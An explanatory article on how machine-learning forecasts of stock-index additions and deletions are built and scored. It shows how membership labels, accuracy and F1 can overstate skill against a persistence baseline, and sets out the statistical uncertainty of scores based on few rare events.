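# Overfitting and unreliable validation in machine-learning forecasts of stock-index changes and other rare financial events

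## What is an index-change forecast, and how is one tested?

An index-change forecast is a prediction of which companies will join or leave a stock index, such as the S&P 500, within a given period. Traders have long made these predictions using judgement and simple rules, and researchers now also train machine-learning models to make them. A model can score well on past data, including data its makers held back for a final test, and still forecast poorly. Index changes are rare, and forecasts of other rare financial events, such as bankruptcies, accounting fraud, takeovers and banking crises, have the same problem.

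A stock index is a list of companies together with a rule for combining their share prices into one number. The S&P 500 lists 500 large American companies. Its provider, S&P Dow Jones Indices, weights each by its float-adjusted market capitalisation, which is the market value of the shares that the public can trade. An index fund's manager tries to match the index's return by holding the same companies in the same proportions. When the provider replaces one company with another, the manager has to sell the first and buy the second, regardless of their opinion of either company.

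These forced trades have become large. Greenwood and Sammon (2022), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, estimated that mutual funds and exchange-traded funds tracking the S&P 500 bought 0.15% of a typical added company's shares in 1990 and almost 7% in 2020. These figures exclude pension funds and others who copy the index privately. An addition is announced on average about five days before it takes effect, so anyone who knows the name before the announcement can buy ahead of the funds. Greenwood and Sammon cite a Bloomberg report that a 20-person team at Goldman Sachs earned $700 million a year from bets on index changes.

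### Ranking rules and committee choice

How hard an index change is to forecast depends on how the provider picks the companies. For some indices, the provider applies a published ranking rule. One example is the S&P 500 Top 50, which contains the largest members of the S&P 500. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P U.S. Indices Methodology* (2026) sets out the procedure. Once a year, the provider ranks the companies by float-adjusted capitalisation, using data from the last business day of May, and takes the first 45. It then fills the remaining places with current members ranked 55th or higher, in rank order, and adds the highest-ranking non-members only if places are still free. The new list takes effect after the third Friday in June. Between those dates, anyone with the same data can work out the result. A forecast made by applying the provider's published rules to current data is a rule replication.

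The S&P 500 itself works differently. A committee chooses its members from the companies that meet a set of eligibility criteria. Under the February 2026 rulebook, a company coming from outside the provider's main indices must

- have its domicile in the United States, file the reports required of domestic companies and list common stock on an eligible American exchange;
- have a total market capitalisation of at least $22.7 billion, a threshold that S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) raised from $20.5 billion in July 2025;
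- have a float-adjusted capitalisation of at least half that threshold, with at least 10% of its shares open to public investors;
- show positive net income under American accounting rules, both in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters together;
- have traded for at least 12 months since its initial public offering;
- trade at least 250,000 shares in each of the previous six months, and shares worth at least 0.75 times its float-adjusted capitalisation over a year.

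The provider kept the profit, float and 12-month rules in June 2026, when S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected exceptions for very large companies.

A company that passes every test is only eligible for consideration. The committee also weighs the balance of industries in the index and tries to keep turnover low. In its April 2026 consultation paper, S&P Dow Jones Indices counted the companies that ranked among the 100 largest in the American market but were outside the S&P 500. There were six at the end of 2004, two at the end of 2024 and none a year later. Lower down the ranking, the committee has many more companies to choose from. Greenwood and Sammon ranked all companies outside the index by size and found that those added in the decade before their study stood, on average, around 50th. Some of the larger companies that were passed over would have failed another criterion, so the figure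 overstates the committee's freedom, but a forecaster who always picks the largest company outside the index will usually be wrong.

Companies moving up from the S&P MidCap 400, the same provider's index of medium-sized companies, do not have to pass the profit and liquidity tests. In recent years they have made up well over half of the additions that Greenwood and Sammon studied, so a forecaster who screens every candidate for positive earnings will exclude some eligible companies. The criteria also apply only to entry. A member that falls below the size threshold or starts losing money stays in the index until the committee decides that lasting conditions call for a change, so forecasters have no fixed threshold for predicting deletions.

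The timing of a change is also uncertain. The provider has no fixed date for renewing the membership, and because the number of companies stays at 500, a newcomer normally needs a vacancy. Many vacancies come from takeovers. On 1 December 2026 the provider announced that the mortgage lender Rocket Companies would replace Bio-Techne three days later. EconoTimes' *Rocket Companies Will Join S&P 500 as Bio-Techne Is Removed* (2026) linked the change to Merck KGaA's pending purchase of Bio-Techne, so a forecaster would have had to foresee a takeover in a different industry to get Rocket's date right. On 4 December the provider announced that Cheniere Energy and Roivant Sciences would join on 21 December, and that Alexandria Real Estate Equities and Mosaic would leave. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Set to Add Cheniere Energy and Roivant Sciences* (2026) described this second announcement as part of a wider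 reshuffle.

### How rare the events are

Greenwood and Sammon counted the changes in each year from 1980 to 2020. They found an average of 23 additions and 23 deletions a year, with additions ranging from 7 in 1992 to 56 in 2000. For 2010 to 2020, their table lists 230 additions and 225 deletions, or about 21 and 20 a year.

The base rate is the share of rows in which the event occurs, so calculating it from these counts requires deciding which companies could have joined or left the index. Each row in this kind of data is usually a firm-quarter, which describes one company in one quarter. If the pool is the 800 largest companies and, for simplicity, includes all 500 members, then about five of the 300 non-members join in a quarter, a base rate of 1.7%, and about five of the 500 members leave, a base rate of 1.0%. If the pool of possible joiners were instead the 1,000 companies in the provider's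 mid-cap and small-cap indices, the base rate for joining would drop to about 0.5% with no change in the events themselves, so a base rate is hard to interpret without knowing the pool.

The counts also mix different kinds of event. For their study of prices, Greenwood and Sammon excluded companies that were newly listed, taken over, delisted or acquiring another company within 100 days of the change, along with a few that lacked data. That left 87 of the 225 deletions from 2010 to 2020. Most deletions were therefore connected with mergers and similar events, and a model that uses company accounts has to predict those events to predict the deletions.

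### What a correct forecast is worth

Joining the S&P 500 used to raise a company's share price sharply. In the *Journal of Finance* version of their study, Greenwood and Sammon (2025) found that the average abnormal return (the return beyond the market's) fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the decade to 2020. For deletions, the average went from a large loss in the 1990s to 0.1%. In the working paper, they measured the return from the day before the announcement to the day after the change, and the recent averages were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

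Several things seem to have happened at once. When a company moves up from the MidCap 400, funds tracking that index sell while S&P 500 funds buy, and in the 2010s such companies lagged the market by two to three percent over the window. Professional investors also learned to hold shares ready to sell to index funds. Better anticipation of additions may have contributed too, though Greenwood and Sammon call the evidence on that mixed. In the 100 trading days before the announcement, joiners' share prices rose by 11.6% relative to the market in the 2010s, against 6.4% in the 1990s. Some of that rise is a cause of joining, because a company whose price has just risen is more likely to be large enough to get in, so these figures do not measure the reward for an early forecast.

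More recent figures look more favorable for forecasters. In *Hunting Tomorrow's Leaders*, Agrawal, Khalid and colleagues (2024) found that, for additions announced between December 2019 and September 2024, shares rose by an average of 2.9% in the day after the announcement. The median was only 1.6%, so a few large gains pulled the average up. The researchers do not report subtracting the market's return.

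The smaller the effect, the more accurate a forecast has to be. Suppose that half of a forecaster's picks join the index and the other half match the market. With the 1990s effect, the portfolio beats the market by 3.7%. With the later effect, the gain is less than half a percent before trading costs.

### One firm-quarter, from raw data to score

Agrawal and colleagues at Columbia University built a typical model of this kind. One row of their data, for Uber in the third quarter of 2023, shows how the testing works.

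For each quarter, they ranked companies by market capitalisation on the last trading day and kept the top 800. They gave each row a set of predictors, which are the facts the model uses to make its forecast. These were trading volume and recent returns from a price database; assets, debts and earnings from company accounts; and the number of analysts following the company, its changes of auditor and its industry. They left market capitalisation out of the final model because they wanted to find other influences.

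Some financial columns were missing 15 to 16% of their values. The team filled each gap with an estimate, a method called imputation, using the average of the same company's previous two quarters. If Uber's cash flow for the quarter had been missing, the model would have received that average and used it like any other number.

Many of the predictors, such as total assets and market capitalisation, also move together. Strong correlation among predictors, called multicollinearity, makes it hard to tell which of them contribute to the forecast. The team dropped predictors whose correlation with another exceeded 0.7.

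Next the row needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. Agrawal and colleagues used a membership label: 1 if the company was in the index at the end of the quarter, 0 if it was not. Uber's label was 0 because it did not join until the fourth quarter. The alternative is a change label, which is 1 only when a company joins or leaves during the period. Apple, a member throughout, has a membership label of 1 and a change label of 0 in every quarter. Membership can also be forecast without a model by using the persistence rule, which assumes that the next list of members will be the same as the current one.

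The full data set had 22,870 rows from 42 quarters. Thirty-five quarters formed the training set, from which the model learns. Five formed the validation set, which researchers use to compare models and settings. The last two formed the test set, which should stay untouched until every choice is final. A score is called out-of-sample if it comes from data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. The team also used cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring on a part left out. They split the data into six consecutive blocks and kept the blocks in time order. They trained on the first block and scored on the second, then trained on the first two and scored on the third, and so on, which gave five scores to average.

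The winning model was a random forest, which grows many decision trees (200 here) on random portions of the data and combines their answers. It predicted that Uber would join the index in the third quarter. Uber joined one quarter later, so the label was 0 and the prediction counts as an error, although an investor might still have found it useful.

Overfitting and data leakage can both make the resulting score misleading. Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in the data that do not recur in new data. A large enough forest can almost memorise its training rows, including their chance patterns. Data leakage means using, in training or testing, information that would not be available at the decision time, which is when the forecast is made. For example, companies publish their third-quarter accounts some weeks after the end of September, so a forecast dated 30 September that uses those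 accounts involves leakage. Point-in-time data, which are data as they stood at the decision time without later corrections, protect against this.

### Reading the scores

Once every test row has a forecast and a label, four counts describe the result. The numbers below are invented but close to what a year of forecasts for 300 non-members would involve.

| | Joined | Did not join | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
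| Model predicted joining | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Model did not predict joining | 10 | 1,165 | 1,175 |
| Total | 20 | 1,180 | 1,200 |

Accuracy is the share of all rows that the model got right, here 1,175 of 1,200, or 97.9%. A model that predicted no joiners would be more accurate, at 98.3%.

Precision is the share of predicted events that occur, here 10 of 25, or 40%. Recall is the share of actual events that the model predicted, here 10 of 20, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.44. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or only a single near-certain case.

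Most models produce a score for each company, and the researcher picks the cut-off above which a score counts as a prediction. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on that cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the model in the table gave only yes or no, its AUROC would be 0.74, which looks respectable even though the model misses half the joiners and is wrong in 15 of its 25 picks.

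Precision, recall and F1 all depend on which outcome counts as the event. Scoring the same table of forecasts with "did not join" as the event changes precision to 1,165 of 1,175 and recall to 1,165 of 1,180, and raises F1 from 0.44 to 0.99.

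## What have forecasts of index changes reported, and what do the scores measure?

Agrawal and colleagues presented their model as a way to predict changes in the S&P 500, but its F1 of 0.85 on the two test quarters measures the easier task of predicting which companies are in the index. The label recorded membership, so the model got credit for every company it correctly placed in the index, including those that had been there for years.

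The team trained the random forest, a logistic regression and a support vector classifier on a data set with 23 features. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. A support vector classifier separates members from non-members using the boundary with the widest margin. The random forest had the highest F1 throughout.

| Model | Cross-validation | Validation set | Test set |
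|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The forest relied most on three-month trading volume, the number of analysts, operating income and book value per share. The first three tend to be higher for larger companies, so the forest could probably recover much of the information in market capitalisation, which the team had left out.

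### Two forecasts that need no model

Suppose a forecaster simply labels every company a member. This catches all the actual members, so recall is 1, and precision equals the share of rows that are members, p. The F1 is then

F1 = 2 × p × 1 ÷ (p + 1) = 2p ÷ (1 + p).

Agrawal and colleagues do not report p, the share of rows that were index members. If p were 70%, this forecast would score 0.82, and at 74% it would score 0.85, the same as the random forest. A share that high is plausible. The team began with the 800 largest companies, but the 22,870 rows average about 545 companies a quarter, so about a third of the companies dropped out. If 400 of the roughly 500 index members stayed in, p was 73%. If nearly all of them did, p was above 90% and the forecast would score about 0.95 or more.

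The persistence rule, which reuses the previous quarter's list, scores higher still. Assume again that a quarter has 400 members in the data, and that five of them replaced five that left since the quarter before. The old list then has 395 right names and five wrong ones, and it misses the five new members. Precision and recall are both 98.75%, and the F1 is 0.99. Turnover can be even lower. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Bloom Energy, Illumina, and Everpure Set to Join S&P 500* (2026) announced three additions for the quarterly rebalance of 21 September 2026. With three replacements among 500 members, the old list has an F1 of 0.994.

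Agrawal and colleagues do not report which outcome counted as the event, or whether they averaged the F1 over both outcomes, and this affects the first comparison. They used tools from scikit-learn, a software library that by default treats rows labelled 1 as the event, which here means members. If they instead averaged the F1 for members and the F1 for non-members, calling every company a member would score only 0.41, because that forecast gets zero on the non-members, and the forest would be far ahead. The persistence rule would still score about 0.98, so it beats the forest whichever version of F1 they used.

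The persistence rule is still useless to a trader, because it never predicts that a company will join or leave the index. A forecast can therefore score almost perfectly on a membership label and have no value for the purpose Agrawal and colleagues had in mind.

### What 0.85 leaves open

The forest's recall for non-members was about 68%, against 35 to 40% for the other two models, and the researchers called the result unsatisfactory. The forest therefore misclassified about 32% of non-members as members, or about 46 of the 145 non-members in a quarter (545 companies less the assumed 400 members).

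A list of coming additions taken from the forest's output would therefore contain about 46 wrong names each quarter, while only about five companies join the index. Even if the list also included all five, only about one name in ten would be right. This estimate depends on the assumed number of members in the data. If the data included all 500 members, there would be only 45 non-members and about 14 wrong names, and at best a quarter of the list would be right.

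Agrawal and colleagues named some of the predicted changes for 2023 but did not publish a full list. Like Uber, the electronics manufacturer Jabil joined one quarter later than the forest had predicted. The forest correctly predicted that SolarEdge would leave, but missed the addition of Builders FirstSource and the removals of Alaska Air and Sealed Air, "to name a few". It was right about three of the six named companies, two of them a quarter early. At the rate Greenwood and Sammon counted, two quarters would bring about ten additions and ten deletions. Without the rest of the list, readers cannot calculate the precision or recall for changes.

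The team also wrote that the small data set had likely contributed to overfitting, "particularly for predicting company additions". They had hoped to use monthly data, but about 85% of the values were missing. Overfitting that ruined the forecasts of additions would barely change the F1 scores. If the forest missed all five companies added in a quarter, its recall over 400 members would fall by only 1.25 percentage points. So the forest may still have overfitted on additions, even though its test score is only slightly below its validation score.

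### Using the current list as a predictor

A forecaster on 30 June knows which companies are in the index that day. A model can use that list to forecast membership at the end of September without data leakage, because the list is public when the forecast is made.

The predictors that Agrawal and colleagues describe do not include past membership, and a score so far below 0.99 suggests that the forest didn't have it. If the predictors had included the current membership list, the forest could have learned to copy it and would probably have scored close to 0.99. That higher score would not have helped the researchers judge whether the forest could predict changes, because almost all of it would have come from copying.

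Leaving the membership list out of a model's inputs can be useful. A model that classifies companies by trading volume and analyst coverage will sometimes label a non-member as a member, and that company may be a good candidate for joining, as Uber was. But some companies resemble members for years without joining, and some weak-looking members stay for years. Researchers can find out how often a resemblance leads to a change only by counting the changes.

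### The same problem with accuracy

The Oslo Stock Exchange Benchmark Index contains 50 to 80 companies, which the exchange operator Euronext picks from a pool of about 200 every March and September. A Norwegian thesis, *Exploiting the Index Effect on OSEBX using Machine Learning*, forecast the new list with a generalised linear model (the family that includes logistic regression) and with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Both were more than 94% accurate at 30, 60 and 100 days before the new list took effect.

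Labelling all 200 companies as non-members would be correct 60 to 75% of the time, so the models did well by that standard. The persistence rule is a harder test. Aasvik and Sauer (2024), in *Market Reactions to Index Revisions*, studied 169 inclusions and 100 exclusions in the same index from 2003 to 2023. With two reviews a year, there were six to seven changes per review on average. Predicting no change would then be correct for about 193 or 194 of the 200 companies, or about 97%.

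Aasvik and Sauer may have left some changes out of their sample, which would make the 97% too high. But it would fall to 94% only if there were 12 changes per review, nearly twice as many as they studied. The thesis gives 94% as a lower bound, so its models may have matched or beaten the persistence rule in some tests, but the 94% alone is not evidence that they did. It is also unsurprising that accuracy held up 100 days ahead, because most of the 200 companies were not going to change status in that time.

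### Counting the changes

Researchers can turn a forecast of index membership into a forecast of changes by comparing it with an earlier membership list. Priya and Ma did this in 2015, in a student project at Stevens Institute of Technology. They trained a random forest on companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies, to predict which would be in the S&P 500 in October 2015. They counted a company as a predicted addition if it was on the predicted list but not on the actual list for July.

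Twelve companies joined between the two dates. The model predicted nine of them, plus two that did not join, for a recall of 75% and a precision of 82%. Nine companies left, and the model predicted eight of them, plus two that stayed. These figures measure what the trader wants to know, and they are very good, but they cover a single quarter. The predictors also dated from September. Any change that took effect between July and September was public before the forecast, so the model may have recognised some changes after they happened.

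Franz (2020), in *Forecasting index changes in the German DAX family*, counted changes over a much longer period, from 2010 to 2019, and used no machine learning. The four indices were the DAX, which then held 30 of the largest German companies, the MDAX for medium-sized companies, the SDAX for smaller ones and the TecDAX for technology. Their provider, Deutsche Börse, ranks companies by the market value of their freely tradable shares and by turnover, then applies its rules to those ranks to decide the changes. For example, a company that ranks 25th or better on both measures enters the DAX. The provider uses data from the last trading day of the month and announces the changes after the close on the third trading day of the next month, so the new ranking is settled but not public during those three days.

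Franz first tried to rebuild the ranking from commercial databases and could not, because their share counts differed slightly from the provider's. He then took the official ranking for the previous month, which was public, and updated it with his own:

forecast rank = last month's official rank + (own rank this month − own rank last month).

Say a company was 28th in last month's official ranking. In Franz's own ranking it was 30th last month and is 26th now, a gain of four places, so its forecast rank is 28 − 4 = 24. If the database overstates the company's tradable shares in both months, the error largely cancels out. Starting from the official ranking also gave Franz the list of companies eligible at the time, so he did not have to choose candidates with hindsight.

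| Index | Actual changes | Correctly predicted | Missed | Wrong predictions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 71% | 83% |
| MDAX | 70 | 44 | 26 | 10 | 63% | 81% |
| SDAX | 92 | 28 | 64 | 19 | 30% | 60% |
| TecDAX | 52 | 26 | 26 | 9 | 50% | 74% |
| Total | 228 | 108 | 120 | 40 | 47% | 73% |

Over all four indices, Franz predicted 108 of 228 changes, and 40 of his 148 predictions were wrong, for an F1 of 0.57. This score isn't comparable with the 0.85, because the two measure different things. The persistence rule, which scores 0.99 on a membership label, would find none of the 228 changes in Franz's task.

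The method did worst on the SDAX. Data on small companies are less reliable, and newly listed or delisted companies, which affect the SDAX most, were predictable only if they already appeared in the previous month's ranking. Until September 2016 the provider could also depart from the ranking, for instance to balance industries, but it seldom did. The 71% for the DAX is rough because it is based on only 14 changes.

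Some of the wrong predictions came true later. In March 2015 Franz's method wrongly predicted that the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1 would join the DAX and the chemicals company Lanxess would leave it. Lanxess left after six months, and ProSiebenSat.1 joined after a year. These were the only two wrong predictions for the DAX in the period. As with Uber, whether such a prediction is useful depends on how long the investor can wait.

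Franz's formula has no weights that he fitted to past index changes, so it can't overfit them the way a random forest can. He could still have adjusted the method after seeing its results, but a formula this short has little to adjust.

### How well do published rules predict?

Even when an index provider has no discretion, outsiders may not have the data to replicate its decisions exactly. The Russell 1000 contains the largest American companies and the Russell 2000 the next 2,000 or so. Until 2006 the provider divided companies between the two strictly by their market capitalisation at the end of May, but it did not publish the capitalisations it used. Franzoni, Moussawi and Ben-David (2019), in *An Improved Method to Predict Assignment of Stocks into Russell Indexes*, reconstructed them from public data, including share classes that do not trade on an exchange. Their ranking put 99.7%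 of companies in the right index, with 61 errors over the seven annual reviews from 2000 to 2006.

This is a membership score too, and most of the 3,000 companies are far from the dividing line. Replication was harder close to the line. In one of their tests, which used only companies within 100 places of it, the chance of being in the Russell 2000 jumped by 82 percentage points at the predicted boundary, compared with 100 for perfect replication. Some of the errors came from the provider's treatment of unusual cases. In 2005, for example, the provider seems to have counted TreeHouse Foods together with Dean Foods, from which TreeHouse had just split, and so placed TreeHouse in the index of larger companies.

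Franzoni and colleagues also worked after the fact and started from companies they knew were in one of the two indices. A forecaster working in May would also have had to determine which companies those were.

A more recent record comes from ORTEX, a financial data company that sells forecasts for many indices. Its methodology paper, *Index-rebalance prediction*, explains that the company makes them by rule replication. According to the product's sales page, *Index Rebalance add-on*, 85% of calls since 2018 (10,302 of 12,133, across 46 indices) were right on the day before the announcement. Three weeks before, 82% were right.

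Accuracy differed widely between indices. For an index that ORTEX calls the US Tech 100, 98% of the forecasts for additions and 93% of those for deletions were right. For the S&P 500, where the record starts in 2023 and covers 72 changes, the figures were 64% and 81%. One would expect this difference if a committee's choice among eligible companies is harder to predict than a ranking. The Russell 2000 had 4,362 changes, so it weighs heavily in any total.

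ORTEX counts a call when it puts the probability of a change at 50% or more, and counts the call as right if the change happens at that review, so its percentages measure precision. Its sales page gives no matching figures for recall, and a forecaster who predicts only near-certain changes can have high precision while missing most changes. In Franz's results, precision was 73% and recall was 47%. ORTEX's record also consists of forecasts reconstructed afterwards from data that were public on each date, not forecasts it had published beforehand.

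If applying the rules works this well, a machine-learning model has to do better to be worth using. A doctoral dissertation from the Stockholm School of Economics, apparently by Michael Klug, found that a simple forecast replicating the index methodology predicted inclusions as well as more advanced machine-learning models did. However, the machine-learning forecasts produced more profitable portfolios.

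### Profit as a score

The two Stockholm findings are compatible. A portfolio's return depends on how far the chosen companies' prices move, so two forecasters with the same number of correct picks can earn different returns if they choose different companies. But a price can rise for reasons unrelated to the index, so a profitable portfolio is weak evidence that the forecasts behind it were right.

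The Oslo thesis simulated portfolios from 2010 to 2022 that bought predicted additions and sold predicted deletions. The best portfolio from the generalised linear models beat the index by 0.95% a month, and the best from XGBoost by 0.32%. Both advantages remained statistically significant after adjusting for common risk factors. But the linear models named few companies, so their result rests on few trades, and both figures describe the best of several portfolios. When the thesis combined these portfolios with the index and limited how far the mixture could deviate from the index, the best advantages shrank to 0.05% and 0.06% a month. After the risk adjustment, only one of the XGBoost mixtures still had a significant advantage, and only at the lenient 10% level.

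Part of the profit may have come from favouring companies on the rise, including some that never joined the index. Aasvik and Sauer found that companies entering the Oslo index gained 2.45% relative to the market on the day before the change took effect, while companies leaving it lost 3.40%, and that these price moves almost fully reversed within two weeks. They attributed the longer-run differences in returns mainly to how companies qualify, since companies that get in have already done well.

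Franz reported returns separately for right and wrong predictions. His strategy bought the companies he expected to move up, bet against those he expected to move down, and closed every position one trading day after the announcement. It earned an average of 5.6% a year while holding shares on only about four days a year. Its largest gain on a single purchase, 10.7% in one day in March 2014, came from a company he had wrongly predicted would join the TecDAX.

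Across all four indices, the companies he correctly predicted would move up beat their index by an average of 0.51% on the day after the announcement. The 19 he wrongly predicted would move up beat it by 0.52%, though that average would have been close to zero without the one large gain. Whether the forecast was right mattered more for predicted demotions. Companies that did move down lagged their index by 1.15%, which made money for the strategy, while the wrong picks beat it by 0.69%, which lost some money.

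## How much can a small number of events show?

Franz's 71% recall for the DAX is based on 14 changes in almost ten years. One more correct forecast would have made it 79%, and one fewer 64%. A score can be this uncertain even when the data set has thousands of rows, because most of the information about a rare event comes from the rows in which it happens.

Agrawal and colleagues had 22,870 firm-quarters, spread over 42 quarters. At the rate Greenwood and Sammon counted, the data would have included about 220 additions to the S&P 500, or fewer if some of the companies added were among those that dropped out of the data. Recording each company monthly would triple the number of rows without increasing the number of additions. Researchers in some fields can collect more cases, but Lommers, El Harzli and Kim (2021) point out in *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* that a financial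 variable usually has only one limited history.

### The range around a recall score

Rows without an event don't enter into recall at all. The Wilson interval gives the range of true recall rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed count. For a proportion p among n events, the 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the DAX, p is 0.714 and n is 14, so the Wilson interval is (0.714 + 0.137 ± 1.96 × 0.140) ÷ 1.274, or 45% to 88%. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when there are few events. If Franz had predicted all 14 changes, the simpler formula would have given an interval of zero width, as if his recall were certain to stay at 100%, while the Wilson interval would have run from 78% to 100%.

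| Forecast | Events predicted | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franz, DAX | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| Franz, MDAX | 44 of 70 | 63% | 51–73% |
| Franz, SDAX | 28 of 92 | 30% | 22–40% |
| Franz, TecDAX | 26 of 52 | 50% | 37–63% |
| Franz, all four | 108 of 228 | 47% | 41–54% |
| Priya and Ma, S&P 500 additions | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47–91% |

The MDAX figure lies well inside the DAX interval, so we can't tell from these results which of the two indices is easier to forecast. The SDAX looks harder to forecast than the MDAX. Priya and Ma's random forest has the highest recall in the table, but that figure is based on only 12 events, so its true recall could easily be lower than that of Franz's short formula on the MDAX.

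### Events that arrive together

These intervals treat every change as a separate trial, but the DAX changes came in pairs because the index had a fixed 30 members and each entry required an exit. The 14 changes in Franz's list form seven pairs on six announcement dates. He predicted both changes in five pairs and neither change in the other two. Counting each pair as one trial gives five successes in seven, with a Wilson interval of 36% to 92%.

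Some companies also appear more than once. Lanxess joined the DAX in 2012 and left in 2015, and ProSiebenSat.1 joined in 2016 and left in 2018. If a database mishandles a company's shares, the error can spoil the forecasts of both its entry and its exit.

A standard correction divides the number of events by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of events in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With pairs that always succeed or fail together, m is 2 and ρ is 1, so 14 events count as seven. If the 228 changes in all four German indices came six to a date, with an illustrative correlation of 0.2, they would count as 114, and the interval for the 47% recall would widen from 41–54% to 38–56%. Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole review dates. When Franz analysed share-price returns, he calculated standard errors that treat changes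 on the same date as related.

### The error in an AUROC

Non-events do enter into the AUROC, so one might expect extra rows to make it more precise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation from sample to sample. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ events and n₀ non-events, it is

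√{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁n₀)}.

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen events both get higher scores than a randomly chosen non-event. Q₂ is the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than both of two randomly chosen non-events. Hanley and McNeil approximated these as Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). The approximations assume a particular distribution of scores, but the standard error changed little when Hanley and McNeil tried other distributions.

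For an AUROC of 0.80 from 10 events and 500 non-events, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. The three terms inside the square brackets are 0.16, 0.24 and 35.5. Dividing their sum by 5,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.085. A rough 95% interval therefore runs from 0.63 (a weak model) to 0.97 (an excellent one).

| Events | Non-events | Standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 |
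|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.027 |

Increasing the number of non-events tenfold makes almost no difference. If the number of events also increases tenfold, the error falls by about two thirds and the interval narrows to 0.75–0.85.

Detecting a difference between two models takes even more events. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 events and 176 non-events for each model. With unlimited non-events, the same calculation gives about 135 events, or more than six years of S&P 500 additions. Fewer events are enough if both models score the same companies, because each company then provides a pair of scores to compare.

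The formula assumes that the rows are independent, but firm-quarters are not. A company that narrowly misses the index in March will usually have similar accounts and a similar score in June. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than 0.085.

### Twenty events in ten folds

Cross-validation lets researchers test on every event, but it doesn't add events. Suppose a researcher splits a data set with 20 events into ten folds of two events each. Recall in each fold can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the model has a 50% chance of detecting each event, about a quarter of the folds will have a recall of 0 and another quarter a recall of 1, even though the model is equally good in every fold. If the researcher instead assigns rows to folds at random without balancing the events, there is a 79% chance that at least one fold has no events, which leaves its recall and AUROC undefined.

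A further problem with F1 is that researchers combine the folds in different ways. Forman and Scholz (2010) showed this in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* with a text classifier, using four folds and 1,504 texts, of which only 15 belonged to the category of interest.

| Fold | Correctly predicted | Wrongly predicted | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
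| 3 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 38% |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |

The same predictions give three different F1 scores, depending on how the folds are combined. Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%. Averaging precision (60%) and recall (94%) across the folds and calculating F1 from those averages gives 73%. Calculating F1 from the total counts (14 correct predictions, 19 false alarms and one miss) gives 58%.

In another of their examples, with 16 events, the model predicted no events in one fold, so precision for that fold was zero divided by zero. Setting the fold's F1 to zero gave an average F1 of 67%. Skipping the fold, as some software does, raised the average to 89%. The pooled counts gave an F1 of 77%.

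Forman and Scholz compared the methods by simulating cross-validation a million times with classifiers whose true F1 they knew. Only pooling the counts across folds gave an almost unbiased F1. For AUROC, they recommended averaging the values from the folds, because each fold has its own model and one model may give generally higher scores than another. Ranking all the scores together therefore mixes different scales. In an example with 38 events, the average AUROC was 0.92, while the single ranking gave 0.80.

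These choices matter much less when the label is index membership, because every fold then contains hundreds of members. A researcher who switches to labelling index changes and keeps the same software settings may not notice that the choices now matter more.

### Why ten folds are not ten tests

Researchers often report the average score across cross-validation folds, with an error bar based on how much the fold scores differ. The usual calculation treats the scores as independent, but with ten folds, any two training sets share eight ninths of their rows, and each fold's test rows help train the other nine models. If the sample contains unusually predictable events, all ten scores will be too high, and the error bar won't account for this.

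Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, split the variance of the average error into three parts. For n rows in folds of m rows each, it is

σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n.

Here σ² is the variance of the error on one row, ω is the covariance between errors on two rows in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. With 1,000 rows and ten folds, the weights are 0.001 for σ², 0.099 for ω and 0.9 for γ. Even a small correlation between errors in different folds can therefore outweigh the part the usual calculation covers.

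Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula applied to one run of cross-validation can estimate the variance of its result without bias for every kind of data. In some of their experiments, ignoring the correlations between test errors made the variance estimate wrong by about as much as the variance itself. Repeating cross-validation with new random folds does not solve the problem, because each repetition uses the same rows.

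*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) measured the effect in a simulation with 90 rows and 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered. The usual 90% intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to work as intended.

Nested cross-validation estimates how far off cross-validation tends to be. The researcher sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting error estimate with the error on the fold set aside. After many repetitions, the researcher averages the squared gaps and subtracts the part due to the limited size of the set-aside fold. Confidence intervals based on this result had roughly the right coverage in many of the examples tested. But the method assumes independent rows, so it can't correct for dependence among index changes made on the same review date.

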